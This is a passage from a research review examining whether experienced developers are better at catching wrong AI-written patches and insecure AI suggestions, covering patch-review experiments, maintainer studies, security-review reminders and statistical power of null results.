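One reason, judging from screen recordings, may be that the students took a small change as a sign of a sensible repair. They spent an average of 21% of their time examining the patches, and only about 3% on those that made large changes, such as disabling a whole condition, which is what the correct patch for the PHP fault did. Favouring small changes is reasonable with human patches but was misleading here. The researchers classed eight of the 12 participants as experts in C from a questionnaire, but did not report whether the experts chose better.

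Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind with 28 participants, including industry professionals and students. Each person fixed one fault by looking through a list of plausible patches from CURE, a second with an existing filtering tool and a third with the researchers' own tool, iFix, which displays the values the program computes under each patch side by side. Participants had 20 minutes per fault.

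| Method | Correct patch chosen | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Looking through the list | 20 of 28 | 11.8 minutes |
| Existing filtering tool | 26 of 28 | 11.1 minutes |
| iFix | 28 of 28 | 7.5 minutes |

People did far better here than in Cambronero and colleagues' study, even without help. One likely reason is that they were told to identify the correct patch, so they knew there was one, while the MIT students weren't told this. A reviewer with a single patch from an AI agent has an even harder task, because there is no other patch to compare it with. The eight failures include people who ran out of time as well as those who chose wrongly.

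The paper reports that the professionals were 40% faster than the students. But it analyses experience only in relation to speed, and does not report how many of the eight people who failed without help were professionals. Everybody succeeded with iFix, so experience could not have made any difference to accuracy in that condition.

### Asking directly whether a patch is correct

Zhang and colleagues measured detection more directly than any of these experiments. They recruited 20 graduate students and asked each to fix eight Java faults within four hours. Twelve of them received reports from one of three repair tools. Whenever a report included a patch, the student had to state whether it was correct before submitting a fix.

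They recognised 21 of 23 correct patches as correct, but only five of 21 wrong patches as wrong. In the terms of signal detection theory, they rejected about 24% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones:

d′ = z(0.24) − z(0.09) = −0.71 − (−1.36) = 0.65

This is close to the figure of about 0.6 for Kaufman and Murali's programmers, who rejected about half of the wrong assertions and a quarter of the correct ones. The two groups were about equally good at telling right from wrong, but the students reviewing patches were much more inclined to approve them. The tasks were different, and 44 judgements from 12 people give only a rough estimate.

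The students took an average of 10.3 minutes to judge a wrong patch and 7.3 minutes to judge a correct one, so they may have sensed a problem they could not identify. Their own fixes were also worse when the report contained a wrong patch. Only 23% were correct, compared with 70% among students who received just a list of suspicious lines.

Some of the 20 students were experienced professional developers who had returned to university, while others had done internships or had only limited programming experience outside their studies. The researchers sorted them into four levels of experience to form balanced groups but reported no results by level, so the paper does not show whether former professionals recognised wrong patches better than other students did. With 12 people judging patches, that comparison would have been very rough anyway.

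### Maintainers' verdicts on patches from AI agents

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, so they know its code far better than participants in a typical experiment.

The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The main analysis used only patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. Reviewers did not know whether an AI or a human had written a patch. They could not run the tests, but METR told them the patches had passed a test-based check. For each patch, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, and gave their main reason.

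In METR's study, maintainers would have merged only about a third to a half of the AI patches that passed the tests. They also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR used this figure to adjust for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were, and concluded that roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not be merged.

This is good evidence that experienced maintainers don't treat passing tests as sufficient, but it doesn't measure how well they detect wrong patches. A maintainer could reject a patch because it failed to solve the problem, broke other code or was badly written. The first two reasons are claims that the patch is wrong, but nobody checked them against an independent verdict. Nobody checked whether the accepted patches were correct either, and those are the ones that matter for over-trust.

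Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated that about 11% of plausible patches for the same benchmark were wrong, though they examined different AI tools. If the rate was similar here, most of the rejected patches worked, and the maintainers objected to something else or were mistaken. They could have rejected half of the patches and still let many of the wrong ones through. All four reviewers were also experienced, so the study has no less experienced group to compare them with.

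It is also often hard to tell from maintainers' public rejections of AI contributions whether they had found an error. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined contributions that open-source maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI output. Some maintainers cited incorrect fixes or a lack of evidence that anyone had checked the change. Others objected to AI contributions on principle or wrote only that the code looked AI-generated, and in most cases maintainers gave no reason.

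Acceptance rates are also hard to interpret. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined changes AI agents made to build files, the scripts that assemble a program from its parts. Developers merged a high proportion of the changes with few edits and sometimes praised the agent. The researchers took this as a sign of trust, but also found that some of the changes introduced poor practices. A high merge rate could mean that most of the changes were good or that reviewers missed their problems.

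Before the current agents existed, developers at Facebook made similar judgements about patches from SapFix, the company's own repair tool. Eladawy and colleagues cite a report that the developers judged 48% of the patches correct, but altered half of those. They were professionals working on their employer's code and were clearly selective, but the figures again measure the developers' opinions, not how often those opinions were right.

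### Why so few experiments include professionals

Winter and colleagues reviewed 260 publications on automated program repair, collected up to December 2019. Only 17 (6.5%) included a study with human participants, and one of those relied on a single developer. Of the 186 papers that introduced a new tool or technique, about a third claimed that it would help developers without presenting a human study to support the claim. Researchers can test a repair tool on hundreds of stored faults overnight, but a study with professionals takes hours of paid time from each participant.

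A planned study, *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to providing the missing evidence. The researchers plan to recruit 60 freelance developers through Upwork and have each repair four security faults in Python, two with an AI assistant and two without. Participants will see one set of tests while they work. After each submission, the researchers will also run hidden tests that attack the same weakness in other ways, so they can count the patches that pass the visible tests but leave the fault in place.

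So far, the researchers have run only a pilot with eight doctoral students. Working by hand, the students produced two such patches in 16 attempts. With the assistant, which ran on the small and now outdated model GPT-4o mini, they produced none. This is the opposite of what the researchers expect from the main study, but the numbers are too small to mean much. The students also said they knew little about the weaknesses involved and trusted the assistant's output with little checking.

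The main study should show how often freelancers submit overfitting security patches with and without AI, but it may not show whether experienced freelancers submit fewer. Biolo and colleagues will ask participants to rate their experience in Python and in fixing vulnerabilities, but plan to compare more and less experienced people only on how helpful they found the assistant. Without collecting more data, they could also compare how many overfitting patches each group submitted, although 60 people may be too few for a clear answer.

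## What a finding of no difference can show

Kabir and colleagues, Oh and colleagues, and Eladawy and colleagues all looked for a link between experience or expertise and resisting wrong AI output, and none found a statistically significant one. A non-significant result means only that chance could fairly easily have produced the data if there were no link. The data may fit equally well with a link large enough to matter, so these results don't show that experience makes no difference.

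This misreading is common. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles from ten journals. It estimated that 76 to 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as a sign that the effect did not exist. Eladawy and colleagues similarly went beyond their evidence when they suggested that novices may already be well equipped to recognise bad patches.

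### How often small studies miss a real link

A study's statistical power depends on how strong the link is and how many people take part. For a correlation, the number of participants needed for 80% power at the usual 5% level is roughly:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ atanh r)² + 3

Here r is the true correlation. The inverse hyperbolic tangent, atanh, converts it to a scale on which estimates from repeated studies would form a bell curve around the true value, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For four in five studies to reach that threshold, the true value has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond it.

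Jost and colleagues found a correlation of 0.2 between years of experience and secure code, so 0.2 is a reasonable value to try. Its atanh is 0.203. Dividing 2.8 by 0.203 gives 13.8, whose square is about 191, and adding 3 gives a required sample of 194 participants.

With 20 participants, the standard error is 1/√17, or 0.243, so a true correlation of 0.2 is 0.84 standard errors from zero. The estimate would be significant only if it were at least 1.12 standard errors above the true value, which happens by chance about 13% of the time. The table gives the power for this and stronger correlations.

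| True correlation | Power with 20 people | With 30 | With 40 | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 18% | 23% | 194 |
| 0.3 | 25% | 36% | 47% | 85 |
| 0.4 | 42% | 60% | 73% | 47 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 81% | 92% | 29 |

These figures apply only roughly to the actual studies, most of which used other methods. Kabir and colleagues ran a chi-square test, which compares counts in categories, and they tested familiarity with the topic rather than years of experience. Eladawy and colleagues fitted models that allowed for several attempts by each person. The extra attempts make it easier to detect a difference between good and bad patches, but they help much less in detecting an effect of experience, which differs only between people. Oh and colleagues calculated correlations, but only 20 of their 30 developers had an AI tool whose bad suggestions they could accept.

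### How much a null result rules out

If a study of 20 people finds a correlation of zero, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.44 to 0.44. With 40 people it runs from −0.31 to 0.31. Jost and colleagues' correlation of 0.2, which came from 138 programs, has an interval of about 0.03 to 0.36. A null result from 20 people is therefore compatible with every value in Jost and colleagues' interval.

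Another way to judge a null result is to compare how often it would occur with and without a correlation. If there is no correlation, 95% of studies will be non-significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, 87% of studies with 20 people will be non-significant too. A non-significant result is therefore only 1.1 times as likely without a correlation as with one of 0.2, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. This comparison is a simple likelihood ratio. Halsey (2025) recommends this type of measure in *Saying 'no' with confidence* for investigating whether an effect is absent.

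Several null results together are stronger evidence than one. Suppose three separate studies have 20, 30 and 40 participants. If the true correlation were 0.2, all three would miss it about 55% of the time. If it were 0.5, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. Consistent null results from well-designed studies of this size would therefore be good evidence against a strong link but almost none against a weak one.

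Researchers who want to show that a link is negligible need an equivalence test. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter. They can then call the true effect negligible if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that limit in both directions. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) covers the version for correlations.

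If the limit is a correlation of 0.2, a study of 40 people can't pass this test, because even an estimate of zero would have a 90% interval from −0.26 to 0.26. The study would need at least 69 people to pass with an estimate of zero, and about 212 to have an 80% chance of passing if the true correlation were zero.

### Samples with similar experience

A study can't show much about the effect of experience if its participants all have about the same amount. Most participants in the studies by Kabir and colleagues and by Eladawy and colleagues probably differed by only a few years of experience.

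A narrow range of experience in the sample also weakens the correlation. Suppose experience and error detection have a correlation of 0.3 among all developers, and researchers recruit a sample with half the usual spread in experience. If the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation in that sample will be about 0.16. The study would then need about 320 participants for 80% power, instead of 85.

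The developers in Oh and colleagues' study varied more in experience, with a standard deviation of about five years. The results have a different weakness, because years of experience may be a poor measure of skill.

### Years of programming and measured skill

*Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023) reports an experiment with 37 programmers, 26 of them professionals. The participants ranged from first-year students to people with 30 years in industry. Each worked out the output of up to 32 short pieces of Java code. The researchers scored them by how many tasks they solved correctly per minute and compared the scores with common measures of experience.

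| Measure | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Own rating compared with peers | 0.59 |
| Weekly hours of code review (professionals only) | 0.47 |
| Number of programming languages known | 0.42 |
| Years of programming | 0.15 |
| Years of professional programming | 0.14 |
| Weekly hours of programming (professionals only) | 0.06 |

This sample is also small. The interval around 0.15 runs from about −0.18 to 0.45, so years of experience might matter moderately or not at all. The figure for how people rated themselves against their peers is more informative, with an interval from about 0.33 to 0.77. The code review result is relevant because reviewing AI patches is similar work, but the researchers warn that their reading task may have exaggerated it.

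Larger studies also found that years in industry predict little. *Empirical Evaluation of the Effects of Experience on Code Quality*, by Dieste, Aranda and colleagues, combined ten experiments involving 115 programmers at four companies and three universities. Years of industry programming had no detectable effect on code quality or productivity. Programming experience from university tended to help, as did familiarity with the testing and editing tools used in the task. The researchers suggest that routine work does not improve performance unless people deliberately practise. But the finding about industry experience is also a null result, and a sample of 115 has only about a 57% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2.

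Experience seems to matter most in the first few years. *Do you really code?* (2021) describes a test of Java skill for which 65 professionals solved 19 tasks over two days. The link between experience and skill was strongest in the first year and disappeared after about four years. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015), a review, cites evidence that years of experience matter among students but not among professionals. But in *A theory on individual characteristics of successful coding challenge solvers*, years of programming and performance had a correlation of 0.42 among 32 people who averaged five years' programming.

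If skill rises quickly and then levels off, a correlation among developers who average ten years' experience will mostly reflect the flat part of the curve. It could be close to zero even if professionals were much better than beginners. Other shapes are possible too. In *Aged to Perfection?*, Lopes, Oliveira and Figueiredo (2025) ran an automatic quality checker on 401 projects by 98 freelance developers. The most experienced group had the fewest problems and the middle group the most, although the differences were not statistically significant. An ordinary correlation measures how closely data follow a straight line, so it could easily miss such a pattern.

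A study that uses a weak measure of skill can miss even a strong effect of skill. Suppose skill correlates at 0.6 with catching AI errors, and years of experience correlate at 0.15 with skill. If experience helps only by increasing skill, years of experience will correlate with catching errors at 0.15 × 0.6, or 0.09. A study would need nearly 970 participants to have 80% power to detect that correlation.

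### Tasks that nearly everyone fails or passes

A task can reveal a benefit of experience only if some people pass it and others fail. In Oh and colleagues' study, all ten developers who used the code-generating tool wrote a fixed encryption key into their programs, so this flaw could not show whether experience helped. In Jost and colleagues' study, only about seven of the 138 working programs prevented cross-site request forgery, so the point for preventing it, one of five in the security score, hardly distinguished between participants.

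If 40 people, half of them experienced, review a patch and only two notice the fault, the study cannot show a significant advantage for experience. Even if both are experienced, the result is weak evidence, because two people picked at random from the 40 would both be experienced about 24% of the time.

Very easy tasks cause the same problem, as in the test of the iFix tool, where everyone succeeded.

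### The protection that small studies can exclude

Small studies are better at ruling out the claim that experience protects developers almost completely, because if it were true, very few experienced developers would fail. Oh and colleagues report that only three of 16 developers with at least four years' experience used a secure encryption key. Two of the three had no AI tool, and the third had exactly four years' experience. At least eight of the 16 had a tool, and no more than one of them used a secure key. If experience enabled nine in ten experienced developers with a tool to use a secure key, a result that bad would occur in fewer than one in a million studies.

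Mousavi and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. None of the 22 professionals who used Copilot for the connection task checked that the certificate belonged to the right server. If more than about 15% of similar developers would have checked, a sample of 22 would be very unlikely to include nobody who did.

These results support the claim that experienced people also make the error, but they don't rule out that experience makes it less common. For example, if a wrong suggestion misled 90% of beginners and 70% of experienced developers, a study would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An employer might care about that difference, because experienced reviewers would catch three times as many of the errors (30% instead of 10%).

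### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would recruit professionals of widely varying skill and test that skill directly, using similar tasks without AI. It would record years of work, security training and knowledge of the topic separately, so that researchers could see which of them mattered.

Each participant would then do a series of tasks, and for each one the researchers would randomly provide correct AI output, wrong AI output or none. The tasks without AI would serve as a control. Including correct output would let the researchers distinguish reviewers who can spot errors from those who are suspicious of any AI output. Participants would say whether they believed the output was correct before deciding whether to use it, so that the researchers could measure over-trust separately from acceptance.

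Eladawy and colleagues' experiment with students comes close to this design. The researchers tried the faults themselves and excluded any that seemed fixable in under a minute or too complex to fix in half an hour. Of the 395 faults in their collection, only 15 had both a correct and a wrong patch from the three repair tools. A new study could take its patches from current AI agents, and should pilot its tasks on professionals to make sure that a reasonable share pass and a reasonable share fail.

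The main analysis, planned in advance, would test whether the effect of wrong AI output depends on skill. This takes far more data than showing that wrong output does harm. Suppose that wrong output raises the error rate from 20% to 50% among highly skilled developers and from 30% to 80% among the rest. Detecting the average rise, from 25% to 65%, would take about 21 answers in each of two groups. Detecting that the rise is 20 points smaller among the highly skilled would take about 153 answers in each of four groups, or 612 in total.

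Giving each participant several tasks would make that number manageable. If everyone did four tasks with wrong AI output and four without AI, 78 people could supply the 612 answers, although the study would need somewhat more because people differ in how strongly wrong output affects them. Tao and colleagues' test for an interaction had far fewer answers from professionals. The researchers should also state in advance how small an interaction must be to count as negligible, so that an equivalence test could make a null result informative.

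Recruiting enough professionals is feasible. Jost and colleagues invited 2,138 freelancers on Upwork, of whom 542 replied and 189 completed the study. They paid those 189 people $60 each, about $11,300 in total. A study with more tasks and a skill test would cost more per person but might need fewer people.

Even this design could not show that experience itself makes developers less likely to over-trust AI, because researchers can randomly assign the AI output developers see but not how much experience they have. Developers who stay in the profession for 15 years may have been more careful from the start. The cause may matter little to an employer deciding who should review AI patches, but it would matter to one hoping that junior staff will become better reviewers with time.

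## Whether experienced reviewers lack the knowledge or fail to use it

Experienced developers may miss a fault because they don't know enough to recognise it, or because they know enough but are focused on something else. One reviewer might approve a program that protects passwords with MD5, an old hash function that attackers can break quickly, because they never learned that MD5 is weak. Another might know this and still approve the program because they were checking its readability.

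This suggests a view between the two main ones, that relevant knowledge protects reviewers only when something prompts them to use it. That could be an instruction, a warning or a line of code that looks like a well-known mistake. If this is right, experienced developers could know far more than beginners and still do little better in an ordinary review.

A reminder should help if the problem is attention, and do little if the knowledge is missing. In simplified form:

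share who catch a flaw = share who know about it × share of those who think of it

Suppose 20% of reviewers catch a certain flaw. Perhaps 80% know about it and a quarter of them think of it, or perhaps 25% know about it and 80% of them think of it. If a reminder makes everyone who knows about the flaw think of it, 80% will catch it in the first case but only 25% in the second.

### A second look after a warning

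Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested this on human-written code. They asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years' professional experience, to review a change to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. Eighty of them reviewed a version with an SQL injection flaw. The other 66 reviewed a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one.

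The researchers did not mention security before the first review. Afterwards, they asked participants about their security knowledge and told them the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. Anyone who had missed it could review the code again.

| Flaw | Found in first review | Found only after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 | 7 | 45 |

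The warning helped 46% of those who had missed the SQL injection, but only 13% of those who had missed the unchecked number. The gap would probably be even wider if the two groups were equally skilled. The 28 people who missed the SQL injection overlooked a flaw that most of the others saw, so they were probably weaker reviewers than average.

Most reviewers who found the SQL injection on the second attempt said they needed a reminder to think about security. A few had noticed it the first time but weren't sure it was a problem. Among the 15 who never found it, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience. Inattention and lack of knowledge therefore each seem to account for about half of the missed SQL flaws.

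It is harder to explain why reviewers missed the unchecked number. Spotting it takes no specialist knowledge, and people who missed it blamed inattention or a focus on other things more often than ignorance. Eight had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability. SQL injection is a textbook attack that many developers recognise on sight, but the unchecked number doesn't resemble any well-known mistake. The simple formula leaves out the possibility that reviewers know enough and are alert but still search in the wrong place.

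The experiment had no group that looked again without a warning, so some people may have found the flaw simply because they had a second chance.

### A randomised test of the reminder

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, avoided that problem by randomly assigning 150 people to different instructions before a single review. About 71% had at least three years' professional experience. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which registered new users and contained two security flaws. The code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database command failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, a weak hash function.

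One group received no security instruction, and three others were asked to look for security problems. Of those three, one also received a general checklist with 22 items, and another received a checklist with seven items chosen to fit the code.

| Instruction | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
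| Same, with general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Same, with tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The instruction raised the share of the two flaws found from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times as many, which is a very large effect for one request. The paper says it made people eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. By the simple formula, only about one in 15 of the reviewers able to recognise the logged password as a flaw did so unprompted, as did about one in three of those able to recognise MD5 as a weakness.

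The only person who found the logged password without the instruction worked at a bank that sends its staff warning emails about this kind of mistake. Those emails presumably served as a reminder.

Lack of knowledge also mattered, especially for MD5. Of the 16 people who missed it despite the instruction, seven said they lacked knowledge or experience. The checklists did not significantly improve detection, perhaps because reviewers can follow a checklist to the hash function without knowing that MD5 is weak. One reviewer with a checklist looked at MD5 and judged it a good choice.

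Security does not seem to be a default concern in reviews. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) found, in interviews with 10 developers and a survey of 182, that most did not immediately mention security when describing what they focus on. But telling people to look for vulnerabilities does not ensure that they find them. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) examined manual security reviews of web applications that contained SQL injection flaws. Braz and colleagues describe the effectiveness of these reviews as relatively low.

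### Experience and habits of attention

Neither experiment by Braz and colleagues found that years of professional experience made a significant difference. The 2021 experiment comes closest to showing whether experienced people gain more from a reminder, because the researchers analysed who found the flaw after the warning. Each step up the scale for professional experience multiplied the odds of finding it by about 1.3, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.5 to 3.4. The model also had more explanatory factors (22) than there were people who found the flaw (20), so all its estimates are unreliable. The main models in the 2022 experiment include both experience and the instruction but don't test whether one changes the effect of the other.

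Habits predicted detection somewhat better. In the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the flaw in the first review, as were people who said they actively consider vulnerabilities while coding. In the 2022 experiment, saying they consider vulnerabilities again predicted who found the logged password, but not who found MD5. This fits the intermediate view, since someone who routinely asks how an attacker could misuse a program needs no outside reminder. However, the 2022 participants described their habits after the researchers had shown them both flaws, so those who had found one may have rated themselves more generously.

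### Fourteen engineers and an AI agent

*From Preventive to Reactive* reports a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour among developers working with AI. The researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, and 14 of them then did a programming task with Gemini CLI, Google's AI coding agent. The tasks included letting users update their profiles, setting up a new project and fixing a file upload function that mixed up users' files.

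According to most of the paper, none of the 14 engineers mentioned security in their first request to the agent, although one passage puts the number at 12. Only two caught security problems that the task had not pointed out. Some of the engineers had described the relevant kinds of vulnerability in an interview just before the task. Talking about security in general evidently did not lead them to apply what they knew, whereas the instruction that Braz and colleagues included in their task had a large effect.

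One of the two who caught a problem had about two years' experience. She noticed that the agent's code took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could alter another person's profile by entering that person's number. The other had three years' experience and asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent then dealt with a type of attack that overloads a service, which he admitted he had not thought of. His habit of asking, rather than knowledge of that attack, protected him.

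The researchers found that experience did not reliably predict who did well, but all their participants had one to five years of it. They grouped participants by whether they started work before, during or after the spread of AI tools. Three people in the group that supposedly started before 2022 had only two or three years' experience when the study began in late 2025. The study shows that working engineers can fail to use what they know, but it doesn't show whether developers with ten or twenty years' experience do the same.

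### Reminders for developers who use AI

*The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) tested a reminder on more experienced people. The researchers hired 80 freelance developers, who averaged 9.2 years of software development, to write the part of a Java program that stores new users' passwords. They randomly assigned 20 developers to each of four instructions and scored the security of each developer's first version from 0 to 7.

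| Instruction | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 |
| Use an AI tool of your choice | 0.3 |
| Store the password securely | 4.0 |
| Both | 3.3 |

Both groups with the security instruction scored significantly higher than both groups without it. Yardim and colleagues conclude that asking developers to use AI did not weaken the instruction's effect. The difference between 4.0 and 3.3 was not significant, but groups of 20 are too small to rule out a moderate weakening.

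The researchers then wrote to the 41 people whose first version had left passwords effectively readable and asked them to store the passwords securely. According to the individual results, 24 of the 41 then scored at least five out of seven. These 24 could already write secure code, or at least find out how. They had hours to work and could search the web or ask an AI tool, so the reminder may have led them to look up the answer. A reviewer with a few minutes per patch has less time to do that.

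The other 17 fit the missing-knowledge explanation. Eleven submitted a new version with weak protection or none, and six did not submit one. Several of those six believed they had already protected the passwords with Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Of the 13 people who used AI after receiving both instructions, four still submitted MD5 or another fast hash with no salt. Yardim and colleagues set out to test instructions and AI use, not experience, so their results do not show whether the more experienced freelancers gained more.

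A warning about the AI's advice should be harder to overlook than a general reminder. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password task under four conditions. In three of them, participants had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had altered to suggest MD5. The researchers tried security prompts, warnings that the AI's suggestions were insecure, and published guidelines on password storage.

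All three raised awareness of security, but 32% of the people who received the warning still accepted weak code. They wrongly believed it was secure, and were often confident in their choice. This is over-trust in the strict sense, and inattention is unlikely to explain it because the warning showed them where the problem was. They may have lacked the knowledge to see why the advice was bad, or they may have trusted the assistant more than the warning. The published summary does not compare developers by experience.

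The professionals in Mousavi and colleagues' study knew that security mattered, but none submitted a fully secure program. The participants in Perry and colleagues' study knew this too, and those with security experience copied less AI code on two of the tasks. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, the specialist who kept asking the tool for safer code had some relevant knowledge and was in the habit of using it.

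### Explanations, comments and a required first attempt

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature meant to make people think before they accept AI output, such as requiring reviewers to write down a reason before approving a patch. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants, in which such features reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, while explanations did not reduce it. This suggests that interrupting people can work better than giving them more to read.

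*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several forcing functions on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. The one that focused on the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Participants thought one based on "what if" questions was more helpful, so people may be poor judges of which safeguards work for them. Their familiarity with AI affected how likely they were to revise their judgements, but over-reliance depended mainly on the design of the forcing function.

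Neither result comes from code review or shows the effect on experienced developers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past such a step. If so, the benefit could fade fastest among the people who review the most patches.

Requiring reviewers to attempt a problem first is another way to get them to use their knowledge, and it made physicians less likely to follow wrong advice in Xu and colleagues' dermatology study. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), 173 programmers also solved a programming problem alone before seeing an AI solution with or without explanatory comments. But all of them made a first attempt, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped.

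In the experiment, the comments in the AI's code significantly influenced how closely people's final code resembled the AI's, regardless of their expertise. But resemblance measures only how much of the AI's code people accepted, so the result does not show whether the comments led experts to adopt more mistakes.

### Whether reminders make reviewers suspicious of good code

A reminder might work by making people more likely to object to any code, even when it is correct. Braz and colleagues' experiments cannot rule this out, because every participant reviewed flawed code and neither paper counts false alarms. The eight people who mistook an ordinary bug for a vulnerability show that alert reviewers sometimes misidentify a problem.

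The measure d′ shows how large the effect on correct code would have to be. Suppose that, without a reminder, reviewers wrongly report a security flaw in 2% of sound changes. Catching 12% of real flaws, as in the 2022 experiment, would then give a d′ of about 0.88. If the reminder raised the share caught to 54% without improving discernment, d′ would stay the same:

z(54%) − z(false alarms) = 0.88

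This gives a false alarm rate of about 22%. Any smaller rise would mean the reminder had also made reviewers better at telling flawed code from sound code.

There is some reason to think it did. Participants got credit for a flaw only if they identified the particular problem, and general suspicion rarely leads someone to the right line out of 160. After the warning in the 2021 experiment, all the participants knew that something was wrong, but 45 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number still did not find it.

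Labelling code as AI-assisted is a milder reminder. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code and randomly varied whether a note said that the code's author had used AI. The note changed neither their ratings of the code nor the number of comments they left. Similarly, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* found that a label made reviewers slower but not more thorough.

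Butler and colleagues also describe two studies whose results differ from their own. In one, reviewers at a Chinese technology company rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, mainly because reviewers who did not use AI themselves gave harsh ratings. In the other, which predates today's AI models, engineers rejected patches more often when the patches were labeled as machine-written. Almost all the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code, so the label may not have alarmed them. Some may not have noticed it, since the researchers did not highlight it. The researchers planted bugs in three of the four pieces of code but do not report how many the reviewers found, so the label's effect on detection is unknown.

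Even a modest rise in false alarms could be a problem, because most changes contain no security flaw. If 50 of 1,000 changes are flawed and the reminder only makes reviewers more suspicious, as in the worst case above, they would catch 27 flaws instead of 6. But they would also object to about 209 sound changes instead of 19, which is about nine extra false alarms for each additional flaw caught.

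## Whether laboratory results hold in everyday work

Developers at work have several protections that most of these experiments removed. They usually know the code they are changing, the project has its own tests, and a colleague often has to approve the change. If the change fails, they may have to explain why and repair the damage. A second reviewer alone could make a large difference, since two people who each miss 40% of faults independently would both miss only 16%. The real gain is probably smaller, because the same faults are often hard for both reviewers to see, and each may count on the other to look closely.

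But AI also gives reviewers much more to read. Kwa (2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents write. An AI company is an extreme case, but reviewers elsewhere also report larger changes to review and more pressure to hurry.

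Workplace studies rarely measure over-trust directly. Most measure how fast developers work, what reviewers think of their own reviews, or how often people click "approve", and none of these shows how much wrong code people accept.

### Sixteen developers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial of 16 experienced open-source developers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could use AI, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models that are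 now long out of date.

Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

This shows that experienced developers can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed, but not that they accept wrong code. If anything, these developers were strict, accepting fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. One complained that the AI had made odd changes in other parts of the code, which took time to find and remove.

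However, a low acceptance rate doesn't show that the developers were good at detecting faults. They may have rejected some code for its style, and nobody checked the accepted code for hidden faults. The paper states that merged changes in these projects rarely contain mistakes because of strict review standards, but the researchers did not measure this.

Another developer usually reviewed each change before the project merged it. After review, the participants spent an average of another 15 minutes on tasks with AI and 9 minutes on tasks without it. The reviewers may have found more problems in the AI-assisted work, but the difference in time was not statistically significant, and the researchers saw no obvious difference in the quality of the submissions.

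The trial also suggests how knowing a codebase could help a reviewer catch faults. One developer explained that a particular line of code had to stay to handle an unusual case of backwards compatibility, and that the AI did not have this information. A newcomer reviewing a patch that deleted the line would probably have no reason to object. But all 16 participants knew their projects well, so the trial can't show whether they caught faults that less experienced people would have missed.

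### METR's follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools. Its update (METR, 2026) covers more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so both results are compatible with no effect.

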